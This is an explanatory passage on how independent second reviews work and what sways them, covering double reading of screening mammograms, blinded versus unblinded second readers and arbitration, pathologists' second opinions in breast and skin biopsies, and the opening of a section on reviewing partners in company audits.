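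Such numbers do not always come from women whose mammograms had only one reader. Posso and colleagues reported 16 interval cancers with double reading and 27 with single reading, but they got the 27 by adding the 11 extra cancers that double reading had found to the 16 interval cancers observed. They assumed that all 11 would have surfaced within two years, which is the point in dispute. Duijm and colleagues, whose study was one of the three behind the Commission's estimate, also had no women with only one reader, so they could not have observed interval cancers after single reading.

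The Commission found no estimate of how double reading affects deaths from breast cancer. Its panel recommended the practice only conditionally, after 15 of the 20 eligible members voted that the balance of effects "probably" favoured it.

### How much two readers disagree

English readers who were blinded to each other agreed on 93.6% of women at a first screening and on 97.2% at later ones, when they had earlier images for comparison. Two readers who each recalled just under 4% of women at random would still agree about 93% of the time, because almost everyone would get a normal result from both. Among women whom at least one reader wanted to recall, the readers agreed on only 48% at first screenings and 46% at later ones, according to Quinn and colleagues' counts.

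Paired readers disagreed most when both tended to recall many women, apparently because each flagged different healthy women. English guidelines advise pairing a reader who recalls many women with one who recalls few, but busy units find this hard to organise.

Readers also differ in how many cancers they catch. Among the eight radiologists that Duijm and colleagues studied, sensitivity ranged from 51.5% to 75.0%. Length of experience didn't explain the differences, although all eight were experienced readers. Two breast specialists in the group found 25 of the 37 cancers that only a second reader caught, so in a group like this the gain from a second reading depends heavily on who does it.

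Reserving second readers for the screenings that divide readers most can miss most of the extra cancers. Readers disagree more at first screenings than at later ones, but much of that disagreement is about healthy women. When Posso and colleagues modelled using two readers for women at their first screening and one for everyone else, this kept only 1 of the 11 extra cancers. In Norway, too, the share of cancers that only one reader had flagged was higher at later screenings (25%) than at first ones (20%).

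Two readers can also agree and both be wrong. *Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis*, a Dutch study of 901,133 screening examinations, includes a review of the images taken before 1,446 interval cancers. The reviewers judged that readers had missed 345 of these cancers, or 24%, at the previous screening. If the share is similar in England, the two readers there were missing many of the same cancers, because independent misses would account for only about 8%. But the reviewers had hindsight, so the 24% may be too high.

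### What a lone reader would have found

In the four studies in the table, two readers examined every woman's mammograms. The researchers treated the first reader's decisions as single reading, a comparison that Cooper and colleagues call "hypothetical". The first reader knew that a colleague would look at the same images. Someone reading alone might concentrate harder and find some of the cancers credited to the second reader. A lone reader might also recall more women to be safe. In the group that Duijm and colleagues studied, radiologists who recalled more women had higher sensitivity, so recalling more women could also catch some of those cancers, but with more false alarms.

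The English comparison also leaves out some cancers the first reader might have found. If only the first reader flagged a woman and the arbitrators dismissed her, nobody tested her, so any cancer she had is missing from the single reader's total. Quinn and colleagues published counts that limit how large this error could be. First readers had flagged 3,513 women who were diagnosed with cancer by the end of the next screening round, while the centres found 3,539 cancers at the original screening.

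If recalling those 3,513 women would have revealed all their cancers immediately, a single reader would have found only 26 fewer cancers than two readers with arbitration did. At the other extreme, if recalling the women whom arbitrators dismissed would have revealed no cancers, and all 418 women with cancer whom only the second reader flagged were diagnosed at the original screening, then double reading found 418 more cancers, a gain of 13%.

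Neither extreme is likely, because some of the later cancers would have been detectable and others had yet to develop. Even at the lower limit, the English system found slightly more cancers than its first readers would have found alone, and it recalled 4,584 fewer women. Second readers in England may therefore help as much by cancelling false alarms as by finding cancers. To measure either benefit properly, researchers would need to randomly assign some women to a single reader who knows nobody else will check.

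## What changes when the second reader of a mammogram can see the first reader's decision?

Before digital screening, it was hard to hide the first reader's decision from the second. In the study of film mammograms by Duijm and colleagues, second readers tried to decide before looking at the first reader's opinion, but the researchers conceded that it might still have influenced them. Full blinding would have been too complex for everyday practice. Digital systems can hide the first decision with only a software setting. They also record each reader's answer, so researchers can count how often second readers go along with the first.

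### A Dutch programme that alternated by month

Cooper and colleagues found only one earlier study that directly compared blinded and unblinded second readers in a screening programme. In that study, radiologists in the southern Netherlands switched between the two arrangements every month from July 2009 to July 2011. They read 44,491 screens with a blinded second reader and 42,996 with an unblinded one. Either radiologist could recall a woman without the other's agreement.

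| | Second reader blinded | Second reader unblinded |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| False alarms, as a share of all screens | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Interval cancers over two years, per 1,000 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Sensitivity of the programme | 83% | 76% |

The difference in cancers found at screening could easily be due to chance. If blinding had no effect, a gap this large would still occur about one time in seven. The difference in sensitivity is more convincing (about one time in a hundred) because sensitivity also counts interval cancers, which were fewer in the blinded months. Together, the two kinds of cancer came to 8.9 per 1,000 in the blinded months and 8.6 in the unblinded months. So roughly the same share of women had cancer under both arrangements, and the radiologists found more of those cancers when the second reader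 was blinded.

The Dutch team counted interval cancers under both arrangements, whereas the Barcelona researchers had to estimate them for single reading. Blinding was associated with 0.9 more cancers found per 1,000 women and 0.6 fewer interval cancers. This suggests that many of the extra cancers were not overdiagnosed, because they would soon have caused symptoms. The ratio between the two differences is imprecise because the rates correspond to only about 67 interval cancers in the blinded months and 90 in the others.

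Recalls rose by 4.4 per 1,000 women, or about five for each extra cancer found. Needle biopsies that found no cancer also rose, from 1.4 to 2.6 per 1,000 screens for those guided by ultrasound and from 4.7 to 5.9 for those guided by X-ray.

The same programme used both arrangements in turn, so lasting differences between screening centres can't explain these results. But the radiologists presumably knew which arrangement applied each month, so the first readers may have read differently too.

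### Which decisions do second readers copy?

Cooper and colleagues analysed English data on more than a million women, about a third of whom had a blinded second reader. When the first reader recalled a woman at her first screening, the second reader also recalled her in 74.7% of cases if unblinded and 69.8% if blinded. When the first reader did not recall her, the second reader did so in 2.32% of cases if unblinded and 2.33% if blinded.

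These percentages come from a statistical model that adjusts for the woman's age and for differences between readers and centres, but the raw counts for all screenings show the same pattern. Second readers disagreed with 33.0% of the first readers' recalls when they could see the first reader's decision, and with 38.6% when they couldn't. Among the women whom the first reader had passed, second readers wanted to recall about 1.7% either way. Seeing the first decision seems to have made English second readers more likely to agree with a recall, but not with a pass.

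Radiologists call this sort of influence "alliterative error", a term M. J. Smith used in a 1967 monograph on errors in radiology. He suggested that a radiologist who reads an earlier opinion first tends to adopt it and so repeats its mistake, whether that was overlooking an abnormality or making too much of a harmless one. The English figures support only the second of these effects, although their margins of error don't rule out a slight tendency to copy a first reader's decision that a mammogram is normal.

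One plausible reason is that a recall carries more information than a "normal." English first readers recall only about 5% of women, so a recall marks the case as unusual, while a "normal" is what the second reader already expected. Cooper and colleagues had no record of how readers used the first decision. A second reader who sees a recall might defer to it, or she might look again at the suspicious area and notice a real abnormality.

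The Dutch readers don't fit the English pattern so neatly. The Dutch team later examined the disagreements in 84,927 of the screens, split almost equally between the two arrangements:

| Women recalled by | Second reader blinded | Second reader unblinded |
|---|---|---|
| Both readers | 622 | 842 |
| Only one reader | 830 | 346 |
| Either reader | 1,452 | 1,188 |

When the second reader could see the first reader's decision, the two radiologists agreed on 220 more recalls, apparently because second readers copied first readers' recalls. That copying can't explain why total recalls fell, because under the Dutch rule the first reader's recall is already enough to bring the woman back. If first readers recalled equally many women in both periods, the total can have fallen only because unblinded second readers added fewer recalls of their own. The Dutch second readers apparently also followed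 first readers' decisions not to recall, which would explain why the programme found fewer cancers.

The two programmes' results may differ because of what happens when only the second reader wants to recall a woman. In England the case goes to arbitrators, while in the Netherlands the woman went straight for tests. A Dutch second reader who could see that the first reader had decided against recall may have hesitated to recall the woman on their own judgement alone, but neither study tested this.

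### Why arbitration reverses the effect on recalls

Blinding the second reader to the first reader's decision raised recalls in the Netherlands, but in England it was associated with fewer recalls (3.96% of women with blinding, compared with 4.16% without). The rule for settling disagreements between readers can explain these opposite results.

In England, arbitrators normally see a false alarm only if the two readers disagree about it. If an unblinded second reader copies the first reader's false alarm, there is no disagreement, so most centres call the woman back for tests without a third person reviewing her mammogram. In the Netherlands, she would have been called back even if the second reader had disagreed.

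Second readers copied first readers often enough to affect how many women were recalled. In England, first readers paired with an unblinded second reader recalled 39,407 women. If those second readers had disagreed as often as blinded ones did, about 2,200 more of these recalls would have gone to arbitration. Arbitrators upheld fewer than a quarter of disputed recalls in the data that Quinn and colleagues analysed. At that rate, they would have spared about 1,700 of the 2,200 women a recall. This is 0.23% of all the women with an unblinded second reader, close to the actual gap of 0.20 percentage points.

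The Dutch researchers had already predicted something similar. They gave each disagreement from their study to a third radiologist, who decided afterwards whether they would have recalled the woman. The table compares what the programme did with what would have happened under arbitration.

| Second reader | Disagreements | Women recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
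|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded | All recalled | 3.4% | 7.5 | 22.3% | 83.2% |
| Blinded | Arbitration | 2.2% | 6.8 | 31.2% | 76.0% |
| Unblinded | All recalled | 2.8% | 6.6 | 23.2% | 76.0% |
| Unblinded | Arbitration | 2.3% | 6.3 | 27.5% | 72.7% |

Without arbitration, blinding the second reader raises the recall rate from 2.8% to 3.4%. With arbitration, blinded reading has a slightly lower recall rate than unblinded reading. Blinded reading with arbitration also matches the sensitivity of unblinded reading without arbitration, with about 6 fewer women recalled per 1,000. However, the arbitrators reviewed these cases retrospectively, when their decisions could not harm patients, so they may have dismissed cases they would have recalled in a working clinic.

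Arbitration still eliminated most of the sensitivity gained from blinding. Duijm, Groenewoud and colleagues (2004), in *Independent Double Reading of Screening*, found a smaller loss from panel arbitration. In their series, recalling all 183 women on whom the readers disagreed would have raised cancer detection at repeat screenings from 4.4 to 4.5 per 1,000.

A programme could limit this loss by arbitrating only some disagreements. In *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader*, Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues found that sending only disagreements over low-suspicion abnormalities to a third reader would have lowered the recall rate without lowering detection or sensitivity, whether or not the second reader was blinded.

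### Did blinding cause the difference in England?

English centres chose whether to blind their second readers, and their first readers' recall rates are a clear sign that the centres differed in other ways too. First readers recalled 5.09% of women when the second reader was blinded and 5.35% when the second reader was not. Copying can't explain this difference, because the first reader has no earlier decision to copy.

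Perhaps first readers recall more women when they know that a colleague will see their decision. Cooper and colleagues also suggest that working independently may train readers to judge better, or that centres with blinding may have more experienced staff or screen a different population. About 70% of a first reader's recalls still stand after second reading and arbitration. If 70% of the extra recalls at unblinded readings also stood, they would add about 0.18 percentage points to the final recall rate, nearly the whole gap. The gap is small enough that either copying or the first readers' habits could explain it, and we can't tell from the overall rates how much each contributed.

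The evidence that second readers copy a first reader's decision to recall is stronger. If some centres were simply more inclined to recall, their second readers should also have recalled more of the women whom the first reader had passed, but they didn't. The first readers' extra recalls were also probably based on weaker evidence, which should have made second readers less likely to agree at unblinded readings, yet agreement was higher.

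Six centres used both arrangements, with the second reader sometimes able to see the first reader's decision and sometimes blinded to it. Among the 179,573 women at these centres, the odds of recall were about 12% lower when the second reader was blinded, with a margin of error from 7% to 17%. The estimate for all centres was similar, at 13% lower for a woman of average age who had attended before. Permanent differences between centres, such as the population they serve, are therefore less likely to explain the result.

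But the six centres did not assign blinding at random. Individual readers could change the setting, and those who preferred blinding may have been stricter about recalls in general. Cooper and colleagues counted a centre as mixed if at least 5% of its readings were blinded and at least 5% were unblinded, a cut-off they call arbitrary. A centre that worked unblinded for most of the year and then changed its policy could have counted as mixed.

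The effect also seems a little too large for copying alone to explain. At a recall rate of about 4%, a 12% reduction in the odds means nearly 5 fewer recalls per 1,000 women. Across England, second readers copied only about 3 alarms per 1,000, and arbitrators would have upheld some of those. Unless readers at the six centres copied far more than readers elsewhere, something else must have contributed.

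Blinding did not measurably change how many cancers the English programme found. Centres detected 8.8 cancers per 1,000 women when the second reader was blinded and 8.6 when not, and sensitivity over three years of follow-up was 82.4% with blinding and 82.6% without. Enough women were screened to make a gain like the Dutch one, of about seven percentage points, very unlikely unless other differences between the centres masked it. We would expect this result if English second readers copied the first reader only when she flagged a mammogram, since hiding those flags can't help anyone find a cancer that the first reader missed.

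There were about 2 fewer false alarms per 1,000 women with blinding. The positive predictive value was 22.1% with blinding and 20.6% without. If blinding caused the whole difference, a centre that screens 25,000 women a year would make about 55 fewer unnecessary recalls annually.

### Deferring to a more experienced colleague

Second readers may give more weight to some colleagues' opinions than to others'. De Vries and colleagues studied 83,265 examinations assessed by 11 readers with 1 to 20 years of experience at the service in north-east Scotland, where the second reader could choose to see the first reader's opinion and name. Agreement was higher when the first reader was the more experienced of the two than when the second reader was.

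De Vries and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 if two readers always agree and 0 if they agree no more than chance would predict. Across 81 pairings, it averaged 0.58 and ranged from 0.21 to 0.96. The gap in experience between the two readers accounted for about 16% of this variation.

Quinn and colleagues argue that kappa is unsuitable for screening because it shifts with the share of women recalled. Among blinded readers in England, kappa was about 0.62 at both first and later screenings, even though the readers agreed on noticeably more women at the later ones. Recall rates in the Scottish pairings ranged from 1.4% to 7.9%, so comparing kappa between pairings is risky.

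The evidence of influence mostly holds despite this objection, because it depends on the order of reading. If two people judge independently, they should agree equally often whichever of them goes first. De Vries and colleagues could test this for 10 readers by comparing how often each agreed with the same partners when reading first and when reading second. The rates differed significantly for 4 of the 10, and chance alone would rarely produce more than one such result.

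Agreement had no measurable connection with how many women a pairing recalled or how many cancers it found. De Vries and colleagues take this as a sign that deference did not harm the service, but the test was weak. The 712 cancers in the study average fewer than nine per pairing, and the pairings' detection rates ranged from 0 to 31 per 1,000, mostly because some pairs had read few mammograms. There were also too few interval cancers to analyse, and the researchers could not tell when a second reader had actually looked at the first opinion.

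The second readers' experience may also have reduced the effect in England. Second readers there were more accurate than first readers, whether or not they could see the first reader's decision, and Cooper and colleagues suspect that senior staff more often read second. If so, the average would understate how much junior second readers defer. De Vries and colleagues mention a similar result for AI, whose wrong answers swayed inexperienced radiologists the most.

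### The case for letting the second reader look

Earlier European guidance recommended blinding. The European Commission's 2019 guideline on double reading lets programmes choose between blinded and unblinded reading, and recommends formal blinding only in research.

The most practical argument for unblinding is that it saves arbitrators' time. In Scotland, a pair of readers with an agreement (kappa) of 0.8 sent 36 fewer cases per 1,000 to arbitration than a pair with a kappa of 0.4. The saving from unblinding seems to be much smaller. In England, readers disagreed about 33.7 women per 1,000 when the second reader was unblinded and 35.7 when blinded, a difference of 2 arbitrations per 1,000. But the unblinded readings also led to 2 more recalls per 1,000. Calling a woman back for tests is a much greater burden than a third look at some images, so the saving is not worthwhile if unblinding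 is responsible for both differences.

Copying can also help when the first reader has spotted a real cancer, because if the second reader agrees, arbitrators can't dismiss it. In the Dutch simulation, arbitrators dismissed 0.7 cancers per 1,000 women when readers were blinded and 0.3 when they were unblinded. Blinded readers still found more cancers overall, 6.8 per 1,000 compared with 6.3, though a difference that small could be due to chance.

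Training is a better reason to show second readers the first decision. De Vries and colleagues suggest that newly qualified readers could start as unblinded second readers and learn from their colleagues' decisions. But new readers are also the most likely to defer, so their second readings would add the least for the women being screened. They could learn much the same thing by recording their own decision before seeing their colleague's, as long as the software kept their original decision and sent any disagreement to arbitration.

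## What do second opinions in pathology catch, and what sways them?

Studies of second review in pathology have found errors in 0.1% to 10.0% of cases, according to the College of American Pathologists' 2026 guideline. The College attributes this range to differences in how laboratories review cases and which cases they review. Its main recommendation, that every laboratory should have a procedure for second review, is based on 52 studies published since 2015. Forty of them used existing records, and none was a randomised trial.

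### Why the yield varies so much

The highest figures come from patients referred for a second opinion. In *The Value of a Second Opinion for Breast Cancer Patients*, Garcia, Spruill and colleagues (2018) followed 70 patients who brought a breast cancer diagnosis from elsewhere to a specialist centre in South Carolina. The centre's review changed the diagnosis for 43% of them, as Kerr, Longton and colleagues (2022) note in *Histopathological diagnosis of cutaneous melanocytic lesions*. But the reviewers also checked scans and genetic tests, so re-examining the tissue accounts for only part of that 43%.

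Referred cases are also unusual. *The Driver Role of Pathologists in Endocrine Oncology* explains that pathologists tend to ask for a second opinion when a disease is rare, and clinicians when the diagnosis doesn't fit the patient. A reviewer who receives only cases that someone already doubts will find more to change.

A British study of a broader mix of cases had very different results. Sixteen pathologists read 2,024 cases from five NHS sites. Each read every case in their own specialty twice, once under a microscope and once on a screen, at least in part to find out whether screens are safe to use. *What factors influence cellular pathologists' confidence in case reporting?* describes the design, and *Variation within and between digital pathology and light microscopy* reports that the two readings would have led to the same treatment for 99.99% of skin cases, 99.96% of gastrointestinal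 cases and 99.40% of breast cases. Breast samples from screening were the least consistent, at 96.27%.

These figures probably understate what a second pathologist would change, because the same person did both readings and could make the same mistake twice. They still show that treatment-changing differences between readings were about 60 times as common in breast tissue as in skin, so a laboratory that reviews the same share of every kind of case will spend most of its effort on cases where there is little to find.

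*Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation* (Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues, 2016) cites several studies in which review by a different pathologist found clinically significant discrepancies in more than 10% of breast biopsies. It also cites a survey in which US laboratories reviewed 6.6% of tissue cases before issuing the report.

### Which cases should get a second opinion?

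Elmore and colleagues used a simulation to compare ways of choosing that small share. They had 115 pathologists each independently read 60 breast biopsies from a set of 240, with one slide per biopsy. A panel of three experts had agreed on a reference diagnosis for each biopsy: benign, atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer), DCIS or invasive cancer.

The researchers then combined the readings of each biopsy into every possible set of three, more than 5 million sets. If the first two pathologists in a set agreed, their diagnosis stood. If they disagreed, the third pathologist's reading decided, and if all three differed, the simulation used the diagnosis of middle severity. The table shows 4 of the 12 strategies, next to the result for a single reader.

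| Which cases get a second opinion? | Diagnoses that differ from the experts' |
|---|---|
| None | 24.7% |
| Only those first diagnosed as invasive cancer | 23.9% |
| Those where the first pathologist wants one or laboratory policy requires one | 19.2% |
| All | 18.1% |
| All, with every reader a high-volume pathologist | 14.3% |

Giving every case a second opinion eliminated about a quarter of the errors, leaving 18.1% of diagnoses wrong. If all the biopsies had been equally difficult and the readers' errors independent, no more than about 15% would have been wrong. These pathologists never saw each other's answers, so the difference is an example of readers making the same errors because of the slides themselves.

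Most of the shared difficulty was in atypia. Single readers disagreed with the experts on 52.2% of these cases, compared with 15.9% for DCIS, 12.9% for benign tissue and 3.9% for invasive cancer. No strategy brought the figure for atypia below 34%. Even that improvement may come partly from the rule of taking the middle diagnosis when all three differed, which happened in 12% of readings of atypia cases. Atypia lies between benign tissue and DCIS, so this rule will often pick it, whereas a real third pathologist would not have to choose the middle diagnosis.

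About two-thirds of US laboratories have a policy on second opinions, and most of those policies require one for a new diagnosis of invasive cancer. In the simulation, getting second opinions on these diagnoses was the only strategy that produced no statistically significant improvement, because the first pathologist rarely got them wrong. A policy based on severity therefore sends second readers to the cases with the fewest errors. Laboratories may still have good reason to check these cases, since a mistaken diagnosis of invasive cancer can lead to unnecessary surgery or chemotherapy.

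The first pathologist's doubts were a better guide to which cases needed a second opinion. Getting one only when the first pathologist wanted it or policy required it achieved more than four-fifths of the improvement that came from reviewing every case. Pathologists wanted a second opinion on 35% of their readings, and for 71% of those they said their laboratory's policy would not have required one. Second opinions also reduced errors among the cases that nobody had marked as doubtful, though by less.

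Choosing cases for a second opinion by their first diagnosis can also leave missed abnormalities uncorrected. At the department described in *Digital Pathology with AI for Cervical Biopsies*, a second pathologist must review every high-grade abnormality that a routine reader diagnoses. This can catch a false alarm, but the rule doesn't require a second review when the first reader calls a high-grade abnormality harmless. In the breast simulation, when only cases first diagnosed as atypia or worse got a second opinion, the share of benign biopsies that ended up with too severe a diagnosis fell from 12.9% to 6.0%. However, a biopsy with atypia that the first pathologist had called benign kept that diagnosis.

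Who gives the second opinion also matters. Pathologists who saw at least 10 breast biopsies a week were wrong on 21.5% of cases when reading alone, compared with 26.4% for the others, and groups made up entirely of these high-volume readers did best. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* similarly found, in 240 skin biopsies, that errors were fewest when every reader had specialist training in skin pathology and every case got a second opinion. Early melanomas remained hard to classify under every strategy.

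The error rates in the simulation are higher than in everyday practice because the researchers included many difficult biopsies. All the second readings were blinded, but about half of the pathologists said they usually hide their own diagnosis when they ask a colleague for a second opinion, so for the other half the simulation may overstate how independent the second reader is. Elmore and colleagues called for research on what happens when the second reader knows the first diagnosis, and Joann Elmore later led a trial on this question with a different team.

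### A randomised trial with skin biopsies

The trial concerned melanocytic lesions, growths of pigment-producing cells that range from ordinary moles to melanoma. Pathologists often disagree about them. The researchers sorted diagnoses into five classes, from I (a benign mole) to V (an invasive melanoma beyond the earliest stage).

As *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022) describes, 149 dermatopathologists (specialists in diagnosing skin tissue) each received one of five sets of 18 biopsies. In the first phase they diagnosed the biopsies with no information about anyone else's opinion. At least a year later they received the same 18 again. Nobody told them that they had seen these biopsies before, according to UCLA Health's *Want a second opinion?*

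In the second phase, the researchers showed each participant another dermatopathologist's diagnosis for a random subset of the biopsies. These diagnoses were genuine, but the researchers chose each one to be either more severe or less severe than the participant's own earlier diagnosis. For the remaining biopsies, they said that no prior diagnosis was available.

The trial needed this control group because pathologists sometimes change their diagnosis on a second reading even with nothing to influence them. It therefore compared how often participants switched to a more severe class after seeing a more severe diagnosis with how often they did so after seeing none, and made the same comparison for less severe diagnoses. A relative risk of 1 would mean that the other diagnosis had no effect. The overall results are from the trial's abstract, and the breakdown is from The Hospitalist (2022).

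| Participants' readings | Moving up after a more severe diagnosis | Moving down after a less severe diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.52 (1.34 to 1.73) | 1.38 (1.19 to 1.59) |
| Own first diagnosis was correct | 1.96 (1.31 to 2.93) | 1.37 (1.14 to 1.64) |
| Own first diagnosis was wrong | 1.46 (1.27 to 1.68) | 1.32 (1.07 to 1.64) |

The ranges in brackets are margins of error. A figure of 1.52 means, for example, that if participants who saw no other diagnosis moved up on 20% of rereadings, those who saw a more severe one would have moved up on about 30%.

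The figure of 1.96 shows that pathologists who had once reached the correct answer alone could still be swayed by someone else's wrong one. It doesn't show that they were the easiest to sway. People who get a case right are probably less likely to change their minds unprompted, and the same number of extra changes makes a larger ratio when the starting figure is small. The margins of error for the two groups also overlap.

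English mammogram readers seemed to copy a colleague's decision to recall a patient but not a colleague's "normal", whereas the dermatopathologists shifted toward both milder and more severe diagnoses. One possible reason is that the other diagnosis in the skin trial always differed from the participant's earlier one, so a milder diagnosis could be as surprising as a more severe one.

### Pathologists who said they weren't influenced

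Before the trial, the researchers asked participants how much a first diagnosis influenced their second opinions. According to Healio's *Second opinions often influenced by first diagnosis* (2022), 31% said "not at all", 69% said "somewhat", and nobody described it as a great influence.

The 31% who said they were not at all influenced were swayed too. After seeing a more severe diagnosis, their relative risk of raising their own was 1.29, compared with 1.64 for those who had admitted to some influence. The first group may have been somewhat more resistant, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the two groups' relative risks of lowering a diagnosis were nearly identical. A laboratory therefore can't solve the problem by asking its pathologists which of them can safely read the first report.

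Most participants preferred to see the first diagnosis (85% according to Healio, more than 60% according to The Hospitalist). Elmore told The Medical Republic, in *Should doctors be blinded to first opinions?*, that clinicians described wanting to support the first pathologist and not upset them. Trial participants presumably felt less of that pressure than they would when reviewing a colleague's diagnosis at their own workplace.

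The effect might be larger in practice for other reasons too. Nearly all the participants were board-certified specialists, who might be more confident than other pathologists, and people may take more care when they know researchers are studying them. However, Kathleen Kerr, the trial's senior author, suggests in the University of Washington's *Pathologists giving second opinions are influenced by knowledge of first diagnosis* that the effect was so large because these biopsies are very hard to diagnose. The first diagnosis would have less influence in easy cases, where the slide is clearer. But she points out that second opinions matter most in hard cases.

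The relative risks count changes of diagnosis, so they don't show how the first diagnosis influenced the second. A pathologist who has just read "melanoma" might look at different parts of the slide, stop searching sooner, or study the same cells for just as long but judge them more harshly. To distinguish these effects, researchers have to record how pathologists view the slides as well as what they conclude. *Effects of Prior Diagnosis on Second Opinions and Pathologist Viewing Behaviors*, a randomised trial in breast pathology, covers both. If the pathologist stops too soon, a rule that she must examine the whole slide could help. That rule would not help if she sees everything but interprets it differently, and the laboratory would then have to withhold the first diagnosis until she had made her own.

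### Is being swayed a mistake?

It can be sensible to reconsider a hard case when an experienced colleague disagrees. The skin trial measured how far pathologists move towards a different opinion. Because of how the researchers chose the diagnoses to show, it doesn't establish whether seeing first opinions makes pathologists less accurate overall.

Each biopsy had one correct class. If a participant had chosen it in the first phase, any different diagnosis was wrong, so following it could only do harm. Participants who had been wrong might have seen either the correct diagnosis or another wrong one, so the relative risks for this group combine moves towards the right answer with moves past it or away from it. In ordinary practice, many first opinions would match what the second pathologist would have concluded anyway, but the trial included no such cases.

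Kerr and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the trial, came closer to measuring the overall effect. They took 100 melanocytic biopsies, 20 from each of the five classes, and compared three ways of reading them. In the first, one dermatopathologist read each biopsy alone. In the second, three read it without seeing each other's diagnoses. In the third, three read it in sequence, so that the second saw the first diagnosis and the third saw both earlier ones. The final diagnosis for each group of three was the one the majority gave, or the middle one if all three differed.

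Single readers were right 65.3% of the time, blinded groups 69.2%, and unblinded groups 69.9%. Seeing the earlier opinions therefore did not measurably reduce accuracy. This is consistent with the trial if a first opinion, which is right about two-thirds of the time, corrects some colleagues and misleads others.

The comparison is imperfect because pathologists were not randomly assigned to blinded or unblinded reading, and the later readers in the unblinded groups came from a separate study whose participants had slightly more experience. The margins of error also allow for a real difference of about three percentage points in either direction.

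Where the two arrangements clearly differed was in how often the readers agreed:

| | Three blinded readers | Three unblinded readers |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis correct | 69.2% | 69.9% |
| All three chose the same class | 49.9% | 59.8% |
| All three chose different classes | 9.4% | 4.6% |
| All three agreed, among cases where the final diagnosis was wrong | 19.0% | 29.9% |

These figures imply that all three unblinded readers agreed on a wrong diagnosis in about 9 of every 100 biopsies, compared with about 6 in 100 for blinded readers. Unblinded third readers were also more confident when they agreed with both earlier readers, by about half a point on a six-point scale. In one case that the experts placed in class V, 7 of the 16 unblinded groups settled on class III or lower, meaning at most a melanoma that has not yet invaded deeper tissue. All three readers agreed in two of those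 seven groups.

So letting pathologists see earlier opinions mainly harms whoever has to interpret their agreement. A surgeon who sees three matching diagnoses may take them for three separate judgments, when the second and third partly repeat the first. Blinded pathologists would disagree more often, which would alert the surgeon to more of the uncertain cases. This is useful even if the final diagnosis is no more accurate, because the surgeon can then order further tests or refer the patient.

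### Reading the slide first and the report afterwards

Elmore argues that second opinions should be blinded if the aim is an independent diagnosis. Some pathologists object that the first report can contain information the second reader needs. Ruifeng Guo of the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, told The Hospitalist that this information is sometimes critical, and that pathologists should decide case by case whether to read the report. For example, withholding the report could put the patient at risk if the first pathologist noticed something in a part of the tissue that the second never receives.

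This is a good argument for passing on facts, but a laboratory can do that without passing on the diagnosis. In *The Influence of Clinical Information in the Histopathologic Diagnosis*, a panel of pathologists examined 99 skin lesions and all agreed on 36 from the tissue alone, then on 51 after receiving clinical information. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, as Kerr and colleagues' results show, and clinical details can mislead a whole panel at once. Still, the pathologists got much of the context they wanted without learning what a colleague had concluded.

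Nima Mesbah Ardakani, a dermatopathologist in Perth, Australia, gave The Medical Republic a different reason for wanting the first opinion. If two pathologists differ in a way that affects the patient's treatment, the second needs to know so that the new report can make the disagreement clear. A patient with one report of melanoma and another of a harmless mole, with no mention of each other, could be worse off than with a single report. The second pathologist can prevent this by reading the first opinion at any point before closing the case. Mesbah Ardakani and his colleagues read it only after they have made their own diagnosis.

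Kerr and colleagues recommend much the same approach, with a blinded review first and then a discussion if the two pathologists disagree. This would not be a big change for most of the dermatopathologists they surveyed, who said they already look at the slides before reading the first opinion when they act as consultants. However, they read it before settling on their own diagnosis. A pathologist who hasn't yet committed to an impression can easily revise it without noticing, and nobody else can tell afterwards whether the first opinion changed it.

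Having the second pathologist write down a diagnosis before opening the first pathologist's report would fix this and take little extra time. The second pathologist has to examine the slides anyway, so the extra time would go mostly to discussing disagreements. These would be more common than under unblinded review, and the College of American Pathologists warns that second review can add to workloads, delay reports and cause tension between colleagues. A laboratory short of time could discuss only the disagreements that would change treatment. A record of both original opinions would also let the laboratory count how often its pathologists disagree and on what kinds of tissue.

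The discussion brings back some of the influence that the blinded look kept out. A junior pathologist may defer to a senior one whose diagnosis is wrong, which is perhaps why the College wants reviews to take place in a "psychologically safe environment". But by then both pathologists have recorded their diagnoses, and if they still disagree, a third can start from the slides instead of from whichever opinion prevailed. Neither the skin trial nor Kerr and colleagues' comparison tested this sequence, so the case for it rests on what each step does separately. The blinded look preserves the disagreement, and the discussion lets each pathologist use what the other knows.

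## How well do reviewing partners catch errors in company audits?

A reviewing partner in an audit sees only the audit team's account of its own work, whereas a second pathologist can diagnose a slide before reading a colleague's report. US inspectors regularly find serious faults in audits that a reviewing partner has approved. Their figures can't be used to work out how often reviewing partners miss a fault, because they leave out the faults that reviewing partners catch in time. Experiments provide some of the missing evidence, but mostly on reviewers lower down the audit hierarchy.

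### Judging the team's case

Suppose a clothing company paid $10 million for winter coats that are still unsold and will now sell for only $7 million. The company should record a loss of $3 million. A junior auditor checks the sales records, talks to the company's managers, and writes a memo concluding that the company doesn't need to record a loss. An audit manager and the engagement partner review the memo and agree. The reviewing partner then reads it, discusses it with the team, and decides whether the firm can issue its report.

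If the firm hid the memo's conclusion from her, she would probably guess it from the evidence the team chose to write up. The closest the firm could come to blinding her would be to give her a few basic facts, such as last season's sales and the number of coats in stock, and ask for a rough valuation before she opens the memo. That might keep the team's conclusion from influencing her, but it wouldn't reveal facts the team left out. If the junior auditor didn't mention that a chain of shops had cancelled a large order, the partner would learn of it only if somebody brought it up.

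The rules also keep the reviewing partner's task narrow. Under *ISQM2*, the international standard for these reviews, she isn't expected to establish whether the whole audit complies with professional standards. In the US, the job doesn't include going through individual workpapers (the documents in the audit file) in detail, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *How to prevent late-stage engagement quality review surprises*.

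The US rules also require a reviewing partner to use "due professional care" before approving the report, because a partner who barely read the file would not be aware of any significant deficiency. In June 2023 the PCAOB published an enforcement case against a reviewing partner who had approved several reports without properly evaluating how the teams had responded to significant risks, including fraud.

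### What inspectors find afterwards

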